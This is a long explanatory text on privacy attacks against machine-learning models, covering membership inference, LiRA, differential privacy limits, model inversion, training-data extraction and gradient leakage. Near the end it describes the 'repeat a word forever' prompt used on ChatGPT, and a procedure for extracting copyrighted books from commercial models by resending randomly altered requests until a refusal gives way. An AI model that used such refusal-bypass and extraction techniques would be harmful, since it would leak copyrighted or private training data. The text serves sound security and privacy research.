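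Easy photos get a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. A high loss is good evidence that a photo was not in the training set, because the network learned to fit its training photos. The loss attack can therefore confidently identify non-members, which rarely harms anyone, but it can't confidently identify members.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how an attack's successes are spread across users. Suppose attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but attack B is useless, while attack A reliably reveals some users' membership.

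Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is the share of members an attack identifies when it may wrongly label at most one non-member in 1,000 as a member. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of members, while the loss attack identified none on their CIFAR-10 classifier. They also recommend plotting the whole trade-off between the two rates on a logarithmic scale, so that the low false-positive rates are visible.

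### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss attack applies the same threshold to every record, although some records are much harder to classify than others. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that adjusting the threshold to each record greatly improves membership inference. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, by Carlini and colleagues does this by asking how the target's answer compares with the answers of models that did and did not train on that particular record:

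1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. Ask each shadow model for the probability $p$ that it gives to the record's correct class, and convert it to a score:

$$\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

3. Calculate the average and the spread of the scores in each group, and treat both groups as bell-shaped (normal) distributions.
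4. Compute the target model's score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ for the record, then the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). The attacker answers "member" if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a likelihood-ratio test has the highest possible true-positive rate at any fixed false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test because it reduces each model to a single score. The conversion in step 2 matters because raw probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and don't form a bell curve.

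Suppose a record's score averages 4 in models that trained on it and 1 in models that did not, with a spread of 1 in both groups. The target gives it a score of 3.5, which is a probability of 97.1%. The ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(3.5-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(3.5-1)^2/2}} = e^{3} \approx 20$$

so this score is about 20 times likelier if the record is a member. Now take an easy record whose scores average 6 with training and 5.8 without, again with a spread of 1. The target gives it a score of 5.5, or a probability of 99.6%. The ratio is 0.92, so the score is slightly more likely for a non-member. The loss attack would rank these two records the wrong way round, because the easy record has the lower loss.

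The first record is far more exposed to this attack than the easy one. To wrongly flag the first record only 0.1% of the time, the attacker must set the threshold at a score of about 4.1, and 46% of the models trained on that record score higher. For the easy record, the same error rate requires a threshold of about 8.9, and only 0.2% of the models trained on it score that high.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
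|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri's shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Threshold for each record (Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA's result corresponds to correctly identifying about 2,100 members and mislabeling 25 non-members as members. The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest average accuracy in the table but finds the second-most members, because it makes confident guesses only about unusual records. At the same 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on a small language model.

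LiRA takes a lot of computation. These tests used 256 shadow models, which take about 26 hours to train at six minutes each, although the same models serve for every record in the dataset. Using more than 64 models improved the results only slightly. A faster version trains all its models in advance, without the record, and estimates how often a non-member would score as high as the record did. In the first example above, that is 0.6% of the time. This version found 7.1% of the CIFAR-10 members. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the strongest black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates.

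### Leakage without overfitting

Overfitting is enough to make a model leak membership, but Yeom and colleagues proved that it isn't necessary. Their proof assumes a dishonest supplier of training software. For every training record, the software uses a secret key to compute an extra input that looks meaningless, along with a label, and adds both to the training set. Someone with the key can later compute the extra input for any record, send it to the model and check whether the label matches. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member would pass all three checks by chance about once in 1,000 attempts. Neural networks that the group trained this way lost very little accuracy.

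That construction requires sabotage, but in ordinary models, too, the gap between training and test accuracy doesn't determine vulnerability on its own. One of the Amazon models in Shokri's tests had a gap of 50 points, compared with 34 for Google's model, yet the attack's typical precision was 84% on the Amazon model and 94% on Google's. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 classifiers with identical gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as another at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The more accurate classifiers tended to be more vulnerable.

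A likely reason is that the gap is an average, while leakage depends on how much a model learns from each record. A network can classify most photos correctly without having trained on them and still have to memorize an odd one. To test this, the group added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and measured how much the scores differed between models that had and had not trained on each image. Images from another collection were slightly easier to detect than normal CIFAR-10 photos, and photos with random wrong labels were much easier. Theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman suggests that models may need to memorize some records to reach the best accuracy on new data. If so, developers can't remove this leakage just by training better models.

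*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to overfitting, as measured by the ratio of test loss to training loss. Developers can use that ratio as an easy-to-compute warning sign, but because it compares average losses, a low ratio can't rule out that individual records are exposed.

### The limit set by differential privacy

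Huang and colleagues had recommended differential privacy against such leaks in 2011. A common version adds a small allowance $\delta$ to their inequality. For any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(M(D_1) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D_2) \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. The limit on membership inference follows in a few steps. Let $D_1$ contain a certain record and let $D_2$ be the same dataset without it. Take any attack, and let $S$ be the set of all models for which the attack would answer "member" for this record. If training used $D_1$, that answer is correct, so $\Pr(M(D_1) \in S)$ is the true-positive rate. If training used $D_2$, the answer is wrong, so $\Pr(M(D_2) \in S)$ is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

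$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

The argument holds however the attack works, even if the attacker has the model's weights, unlimited computing power and all the other training records.

The table shows the limit for $\delta = 0$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members any attack can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
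| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which has no effect because it is above 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, but it still allows an attack to find 99.97% of members.

The choice of metric also affects how strong the protection looks. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attack's advantage is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ this is 1.72, which is no restriction because an advantage can't exceed 1. The two limits on the true-positive rate together give a tighter bound but still allow an average accuracy of 73%. Even so, $\varepsilon = 1$ prevents an attacker from confidently identifying more than a few members in 1,000, although it looks like weak protection when judged by average accuracy.

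The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each training step, it caps the length of each record's gradient (clipping) and then adds random noise. Both can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues trained a network to 78.5% accuracy with clipping alone. A small amount of noise reduced this to 77.1%, and four times as much reduced it to 43.3%.

In the same experiments, clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably. When the cap was not too tight, adding very little noise reduced the attack to chance, although the provable $\varepsilon$ was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. This suggests that DP-SGD often protects better than its proof guarantees. But the experiments tested only one kind of attack, whereas the proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, so a developer who relies on DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee is assuming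 that no much stronger attack exists.

The guarantee also covers only the influence of single records. Liu, Wen and colleagues found in *ML-DOCTOR* (2021) that DP-SGD generally reduced membership inference without much damage to accuracy, but did not stop model extraction or attacks that infer other attributes of a person from a model's internal representations.

### Leaks through normal use

An adversarial example is an altered input, so a provider can at least look for signs of alteration. In membership inference, the attacker can submit a genuine record unchanged and receive the same answer as any other customer. The attack needs few queries to the target. LiRA identified 5.6% of the CIFAR-10 members with one query per photo, and 8.4% with 18 queries per photo, which included flipped and shifted copies.

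Keeping the weights secret offers little protection. Carlini and colleagues found that adding gradient information did not improve their attack at low false-positive rates. Answers to ordinary queries can therefore disclose information about the training data, so every answer is part of the attack surface. The people at risk are those whose records the developer used, some of whom may never have used the service or known that it existed.

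## How well membership inference works under realistic assumptions

LiRA, the strongest attack in the CIFAR-10 tests, found 8.4% of members while wrongly flagging one non-member in 1,000. The researchers chose the training data, trained the target and shadow models the same way, and made half of the test records members. An outsider attacking a company's model may have none of these advantages.

### What the strong attacks assume

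Shadow models help only if the attacker trains them on data like the target's. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, explain why such data is hard to get for language models. It should come from the same distribution as the target's data but hardly overlap with it. Developers usually collect everything they can find on the web, so independently collected datasets share many texts.

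LiRA also needs dozens or hundreds of shadow models. Training them takes about a day of computing for a small image classifier, but few attackers can afford to train even one large language model.

The attacker may not know the developer's training settings either. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) ran LiRA on image classifiers, each trained on 30,000 CIFAR photos. They varied the data augmentation, the random changes made to training images so that the network sees many versions of each. When the target used a single augmentation method, an attacker who knew this and trained the shadow models the same way did up to five times better.

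| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 19.56% |
| Erasing random patches | 76.5% | 9.95% |
| Random crops | 84.3% | 0.73% |
| All methods combined | 89.2% | 0.18% |

In these tests, ordinary good practice made the classifier more accurate and removed almost all of the leak that LiRA could find. Stopping training early also weakened the attack, but it made the classifier less accurate. When all the methods were combined, copying the developer's settings made the attack worse, perhaps because the shadow models could not reproduce the random versions of the training images that the target had seen. This is a reason for caution about the 0.18%, since an attack that gets worse with more knowledge is probably not the best one available. Carlini's CIFAR-10 classifier was slightly more accurate than the best classifier in these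 tests and still leaked far more.

### The base rate

The membership game also assumes that half of the candidates are members. Suppose instead that an attacker has the records of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in a hospital's training data. An attack that finds 10% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so about half of the people it flags are members.

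The general formula for precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $p$ is the base rate, the share of candidates who are members, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies the same attack to 100,000 candidates at different base rates.

| Base rate | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Precision |
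|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

If 1% of the records an attacker tests are members, finding 10% of those members with 95% precision requires a false-positive rate of about one in 19,000.

An accusation here raises the probability of membership from 1% to 50%, which is a large change but still poor evidence. Each accusation multiplies the odds of membership by TPR divided by FPR, which is 100 in this case, so an attacker who already has grounds for suspicion ends up more certain. If the attacker knows who visited the hospital that year, and half of those people are members, the same attack's accusations are right 99% of the time. A threat model for membership inference therefore has to state what the attacker knows about the candidates before querying the model.

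### Language models trained on web text

Duan and colleagues tested five attacks that need no shadow models on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public text collection with its own test set, so members and non-members came from the same sources. One attack uses the model's loss on a text, and three others adjust that loss for the text's difficulty, for example by subtracting another language model's loss on it. The fifth uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

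The group measured success mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5. No attack reached 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the best AUC was 0.717. On the Pile as a whole, the best was 0.558. Results at a false-positive rate of 1% followed the same pattern.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, language models train on huge datasets, usually with about one pass over each text, while classifiers train over many passes. In another set of models, trained with different numbers of passes, the attacks improved steadily with each pass. Second, non-member texts overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the GitHub non-members.

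This overlap makes membership hard to define. A company that wants to keep "Product launch in Q2, 2025" secret gains little if the model was trained on "Launching product in Q2, 2025" instead. When Duan's group replaced 5% of the tokens in member texts with similar ones, a threshold that flagged 10% of non-members flagged only 8.2% of the reworded Wikipedia texts and 4.0% of the reworded scientific papers. The attacks classified most of these texts as non-members, although most of their content had been in the training data. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a piece of information has stayed secret.

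Other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7, and sometimes above 0.8, on similar models. Developers often don't publish their training data, so these researchers had to guess which texts were members and collect non-members separately, usually by taking texts written after the model was trained. Duan's group showed that attacks tested this way were partly detecting the age of the text. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, while the members dated from before March 2020, the best AUC on the largest Pythia model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

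Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how widespread the problem was. They built simple classifiers that never query the model and only look for differences between the two sets of texts. These beat the best published attack on all eight test sets that they examined, including these four:

| Test set | Clue in the data | Members found by the best published attack | Members found without the model |
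|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events | Words typical of older or newer pages | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Scientific papers | Years in the citations | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Project Gutenberg e-books | Format of the preface, such as ".htm" or ".html" links | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions | Characters that a translation program never writes | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The false-positive rate was 5% for the Wikipedia pages and at most 1% for the others. Even papers posted a month apart differed enough for a baseline to match the best attack, because topics change so quickly. Das and colleagues conclude that results on these test sets provide no information about how much a model leaks, though the attacks may also have picked up some real leakage. They recommend testing only on models whose developers split the data at random, as with the Pile.

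### Strong attacks at scale

The near-chance results on Pythia might only mean that the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at full strength. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random samples of C4, a collection of web text. The largest training sets held 50 million texts. Each attack used 128 shadow models, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

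LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset whose size suits the model. The AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for one with 85 million. Repetition again made a large difference, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after the first pass over the data to 0.797 after the tenth.

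AUC is an average, so it could hide a few records that the attack identifies with certainty. The group also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, and 713 of them were. Half of all the candidates in this test were members. If only 1% had been members, accusations based on equally strong evidence would be right less than 3% of the time. LiRA did much better on CIFAR-10, where its most confident accusations were almost always right.

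LiRA's answers were also unstable, since for many texts they could reverse when the researchers changed only the random order of the training data. Texts were easier to identify if the model saw them late in training, if they were longer, or if they contained unusual words.

These results give a rough upper limit on how well attacks that use less compute can work against models of this kind. They are weaker evidence about today's commercial systems, which have far more than 1 billion parameters, because vulnerability did not change steadily with model size. When Hayes's group held the training set fixed, larger models were more vulnerable.

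### Fine-tuned models and whole documents

Many companies fine-tune a language model, training a finished model further on a smaller dataset of their own, which may include private material such as customer emails. They often make several passes over this data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on blog posts to predict the author's gender, age or star sign. After ten passes over the posts, an attack with five shadow models per task had an AUC of 0.663 for gender, 0.730 for age and 0.832 for star sign.

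Fine-tuning also removes the cost barrier to making shadow models, because the attacker can download the same base model and needs only a few thousand texts to fine-tune it. Those texts must resemble the company's own, and similar texts may be hard to get if the company used internal documents.

Attackers can also combine evidence from many texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, add up weak signals from single paragraphs to test a whole document or a collection of documents. They conclude that membership inference works on large language models, but only when the attacker tests several documents together.

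Combining scores from many paragraphs strengthens an attack for the same reason that Homer's DNA test worked, which is that tiny differences at thousands of positions added up. Suppose an attack's scores on single paragraphs follow bell curves, and the average score is 0.1 standard deviations higher for members. The attack's AUC is then 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the attacker averages the scores of 1,000 independent paragraphs, the gap grows to 3.2 standard deviations of the averaged score, and the AUC rises to about 0.99. Real gains are smaller because paragraphs from one document resemble one another.

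Tests on whole documents need matching non-members just as much as tests on short texts do. The results for scientific papers and e-books in Das's table came from document-level tests, and the baselines easily outperformed the attacks there. Attacks that combine texts can detect a publisher with thousands of articles in the training data much more easily than a person who appears in it once, so they matter more for copyright than for individual privacy.

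### A review that finds the threat weak

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that the threat is weak even for classifiers, where the attacks work best. They reviewed 13 well-known black-box attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. For an attack to count as a real threat, they require it to meet four conditions:

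| Condition | Threshold | Combinations or attacks that met it |
|---|---|---|
| The target is not overfitted | Gap between training and test accuracy of at most 10 points | 10 of 37 with enough information |
| The target is good enough to deploy | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published | 12 of 50 with enough information |
| Accusations are reliable | Precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10% | 16 of 61 |
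| The attack is affordable | No more than one extra model, and few queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

No combination met all four conditions. One attack on a classifier of handwritten digits came close. It met the first three, but it needed 50 extra models and identified only one member.

A fifth condition, according to Jebreel and colleagues, is that the training data must cover the whole population for membership to reveal a private attribute with certainty. Otherwise the matching record might belong to someone else with the same known details, so the person can plausibly deny being in the data. But if the data cover everyone, as in a census, membership is already known. They conclude that differential privacy often reduces accuracy more than the threat justifies, and point out that in medicine even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences. They prefer preventing overfitting and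 replacing unusual values in the data with synthetic ones.

The review persuasively criticizes how researchers tested their attacks. Many attacked networks that had memorized small training sets, and many assumed a base rate of 50%. Its conditions are less convincing as a definition of a real threat. Its cost limit rules out LiRA, although many attackers could afford the shadow models for a small classifier. Its first two conditions, low overfitting and competitive test accuracy, can also conflict. For the Texas hospital data, the best published test accuracy it lists is 57%. Two of the models that came within five points of that got 81% and 100% of their training records right, so both were heavily overfitted. A hospital with similar data might deploy such a model because it has nothing better.

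The argument from deniability is strong if the attacker knows only a person's age, sex and postcode, which many people share, but weak if the attacker has a full clinical record, which hardly anyone else will match. Jebreel and colleagues would answer that an attacker with so much information is unrealistic, but an insurer or a former clinic employee might well have it.

### The records most at risk

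The review's data also support the opposite view, that a few people face a serious risk. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Among 100,000 candidates with 1,000 members, that would mean 22 correct accusations and one wrong one. A low base rate therefore does not protect the most exposed records, because the attacker can use a stricter threshold and accuse fewer people. On the Texas hospital data, LiRA found 33.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With the same mix of candidates, that would mean 332 correct accusations and 99 wrong ones.

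Long and colleagues built an attack around this idea. They select the 10% of records whose features are farthest from those of their nearest neighbours. They then train models without these records to learn what losses to expect for non-members, and label a record a member only when the target model's loss on it is improbably low.

Such exposed outliers are the main reason to measure the worst case instead of an attack's average accuracy. People whose records stand out, such as patients with a rare disease, may have the greatest need for privacy. They are probably also among those hurt most when differential privacy lowers a model's accuracy, because the model has few similar cases to learn from.

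Worst-case figures have a weakness too, because a result such as "2.2% of members" may describe a different 2.2% each time a model is retrained. Jebreel and colleagues cite evidence that attacks flag different records when the same target is retrained from another random start, and Hayes's group saw the same instability in language models. A person in the data therefore has a small chance of exposure in each new model, and the risk adds up if a company keeps releasing them.

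### Attackers who see several models

Most tests give the attacker access to only one model. But companies often train several models on one dataset, for example to estimate age, gender and race from the same face photos, and offer each as a separate service. The attacker may know that the models share data, because developers often name the dataset in their documentation.

Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3, studied attackers with access to several models trained on the same data. An additional model can't hurt an attacker who uses the evidence optimally, because the attacker can ignore it. If the models leaked independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply, so two models that each gave a ratio of three in favor of membership would together give nine. Because these models share training data, they do not leak independently, so the real gain is smaller and depends on how different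 their tasks are.

Their attack adapts Shokri's shadow-model method. For each record, the attacker joins the predictions, losses and confidence scores from all the tasks into one list, and trains the attack model on these lists. This requires the shadow models for every task to use the same members and non-members.

| Data and tasks | Best AUC from one model | AUC from all three models |
|---|---|---|
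| Face photos (UTKFace): age, gender, race | 0.793 | 0.925 |
| Celebrity photos (CelebA): gender, open mouth, big nose | 0.649 | 0.732 |
| Skin lesions: diagnosis, age, place on the body | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| Blog posts: gender, age, star sign | 0.832 | 0.888 |

Even a model that seemed safe on its own could strengthen an attack that combined several models. On the celebrity photos, the AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six. Returning only labels weakened the attack on UTKFace, but its AUC was still 0.775, compared with an average of 0.620 for attacks on single models.

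The base rate still limits what this attacker can prove about one person. At a 1% false-positive rate on UTKFace, the combined attack found 10.5% of members, about twice as many as the best single attack. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were members, an attack with those rates would correctly flag 105 members and wrongly flag 990 non-members. The attacker also needed shadow data from the same distribution as the training data.

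Training with differential privacy reduced the combined attack's AUC on UTKFace from 0.879 to 0.519, but lowered the race classifier's accuracy from 76.6% to 67.0%. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ was 22.7, far too large for a useful guarantee. Training one network for all three tasks also reduced the AUC, from 0.960 to 0.799 in a separate test, but lowered accuracy on race from 75.4% to 62.5%.

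## From membership to recovering and auditing training data

A membership inference attacker must already have the record being tested. Other attacks on training data recover information the attacker does not have, and two of them are older than the shadow-model attack.

| First paper | Attack | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Property inference | A fact about the training set as a whole, such as the speakers' accents |
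| 2014 | Model inversion | A missing detail about one person, or a picture of them |
| 2016 | Membership inference with shadow models | Whether a given record was in the training data |
| 2020 | Training-data extraction from language models | Passages of the training data |

Property inference and model inversion preceded membership inference on trained models. Training-data extraction builds directly on membership inference, because one of its steps is a membership test.

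### Property inference

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, asked whether a company that sells a trained classifier also gives away what made its training data good. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and has the classifier's parameters, which buyers can often dig out of the software. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a property, such as "all the speakers had Indian accents".
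2. Collect many datasets, some with the property and some without, and train a classifier on each.
3. Turn each classifier's parameters into lists of numbers.
4. Train a meta-classifier to predict from such a list whether the training data had the property.
5. Give it the lists from the target.

Shadow models later used the same design, with membership in place of the property.

On a speech recognizer, the meta-classifier found 91% of the lists that came from Indian-accented training data, and it was right about 75% of the lists it labeled that way. When the group kept only the five speech sounds on which the accents differed most, these figures rose to 98% and 95%. In a second test, the attack inferred with 95% precision whether an internet traffic classifier had trained on visits to Google's search engine.

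Many of the lists behind these figures come from the same model and are not independent tests, because each list describes one speech sound or one data point stored in the classifier. The group also used strongly biased training sets and conceded that classifiers trained this way would probably perform too badly to sell. They did not attack commercial products because they had no legal permission.

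Ateniese and colleagues argue that differential privacy does nothing against this attack, because it protects individual records, and the accent of most speakers is a property of the whole dataset.

### Model inversion

In 2014 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a linear model that suggests a starting dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's age, medical history and genetic markers. The attacker knows everything about the patient except one marker, and also knows the dose $y$. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, describe the method. The attacker tries every possible value $v$ of the marker and picks the one that maximizes

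$$\text{err}\big(y,\, f(v, x_2, \ldots, x_t)\big) \cdot p(v)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_2, \ldots, x_t$ are the known features, err is the probability of the model being wrong by that much, and $p(v)$ is how common the value is.

Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of patients carry three variants of a marker, for which the model would suggest doses of 5, 4 and 2.5 milligrams. The patient's dose is 3 milligrams, and the model is typically off by 1. The attacker multiplies each variant's frequency by how well its suggested dose fits the patient's, which gives 0.08, 0.18 and 0.09. The attacker therefore guesses the second variant, although the third fits the dose best.

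The attack predicted the marker about as well as a linear model trained on the original data to predict it. This suggests that the attacker mostly learned the general link between gene and dose.

The 2015 paper tested the method on decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys and hosted by BigML, a machine-learning service. The method did badly, and would have wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a person had watched pornographic videos in the past year. But BigML's downloadable trees also included the number of training records that had followed each path. An attack that used these counts had no false positives on people in the training data, and was significantly less precise on everyone else. This difference shows that the trees leaked information specifically about people in the training data. The warfarin result does not clearly show such a leak.

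In face recognition, the attacker cannot try every possible value, because an image has about 10,000 pixels. Instead, the attacker searches for the image that makes the network most confident in a chosen name. This resembles a targeted search for an adversarial example, but without a perturbation budget, because the attacker has no original image to stay close to. Skilled online workers who saw the result picked the right person from a line-up almost 95% of the time when the target was a softmax classifier. They did worse on two networks with more layers, but still much better than chance.

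The attack works because each class is one person. If the class were "dog", the same search would at best find something that looks typical of dogs, not a photo from the training data. The attack also needs detailed confidence scores. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the scores could drastically weaken it, though they did not test an attack adapted to the rounding. *The Secret Revealer* reported that earlier attempts to invert even simple neural networks had given unconvincing results, and that a new attack using a generative model succeeded on deep ones.

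### Generating text and ranking it

Nobody can test every possible sentence for membership. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got around this by letting the model propose the candidates, since text that a language model has memorized is text it is likely to write. Their first attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 1.6 billion parameters in its largest version, had two steps:

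1. Generate 200,000 texts.
2. Sort them by perplexity and inspect those with the lowest values.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so step 2 applies the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues to the model's own output. For example, if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

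The attack recovered varied memorized text, most of it harmless. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of the user guidelines of one website, Vaughn Live. Others were licence texts that occur thousands of times in the training data. The more interesting samples included Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. Carlini's group grades memorized text by $k$, the number of training documents that contain it, because leaking a secret from one document is much worse than leaking a licence that appears in thousands. Everything this first attack recovered had probably appeared many times in the training data.

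It also had many false positives, mostly texts that repeated one phrase, just as easy photos cause false positives in the loss attack. As with losses, the attacker can adjust for a text's difficulty by dividing its perplexity by another model's perplexity on the same text. Suppose a repeated phrase has a perplexity of 1.5 in both GPT-2 and a smaller model, while someone's address has 3 in GPT-2 and 60 in the smaller one. The phrase ranks first by GPT-2's perplexity alone, but the address ranks first by the ratio.

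The membership test here only has to shorten the list that a person then checks against the web or the training data, so it does not have to be very reliable.

Researchers still use this two-step design. *AttenMIA* (2026) ranks GPT-2's output by signals from the model's attention layers, which requires white-box access. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), Carlini's group later found that memorization increases with model size, prompt length and the number of times a text is repeated in the training data.

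In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from several language models. ChatGPT had been trained to behave as an assistant instead of continuing a text, which hid most of its memorization. When the researchers asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever, it sometimes produced training data. Since OpenAI had not published that data, the researchers counted output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched a large collection of web text that OpenAI had probably used.

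### Whole books from commercial models

Researchers have since turned to long copyrighted texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 models had memorized some books about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimate. For most of their measurements, they slid a window along a book, prompted the model with the first part of the window and checked whether it continued with the rest. This test requires the book, so it shows what the model has memorized but not that someone without the book could extract it. However, the group also reproduced nearly all of one Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short opening prompt.

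Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with four commercial models in August and September 2025, with access to their text replies only:

1. Give the model the first sentence or so of a book and ask it to continue word for word. If it refuses, send randomly altered versions of the request, with changed capitals or swapped characters, until one works or 10,000 have failed.
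2. If the reply roughly matches the book, ask the model to continue, again and again, until it refuses, reaches an end or uses up the query budget.
3. Compare the output with the book, counting only long, nearly exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
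| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The table shows each model's best single run, and the settings differed between models, so it does not rank them. The book it covers was also unusually easy to extract. The group attempted 13 books, mostly ones that Llama was known to have memorized, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them under copyright. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. When the group checked again in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

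### Reconstructing records from shared gradients

The attacks so far target a finished model, but in federated learning an attacker can watch the training itself. *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2020) describes federated learning as training in which the data stays on many separate devices. Each device computes an update from its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates and returns the new model. The devices send either gradients or new weights. If a device sends new weights after a single training step, the server can recover the gradient by subtracting them from the old weights and dividing by the step size.

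A server can sometimes recover a training record from its gradient with simple arithmetic. Suppose a phone trains the toy spam filter on one message that contains "free" twice and "meeting" once, and that the user has marked as spam. The filter gives the message a spam probability of $p = 0.82$. For this model the slope of the loss is $(p-y)\,x_i$ for the weight of word $i$ and $p-y$ for the constant term, where $x_i$ is the word's count and $y$ is 1 for spam. The phone therefore sends −0.365 for "free", −0.182 for "meeting" and −0.182 for the constant term. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets 2 and 1, the exact word counts. Because the third number is negative, the server can also tell that the label was spam.

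Averaging over several messages protects less than one might expect. If the phone also trains on a legitimate message that contains "meeting" three times, the same division gives 2.05 and 0.95. The second message contributed almost nothing to the gradient because the filter was already almost certain about it, and the messages that the model gets most wrong are the most exposed.

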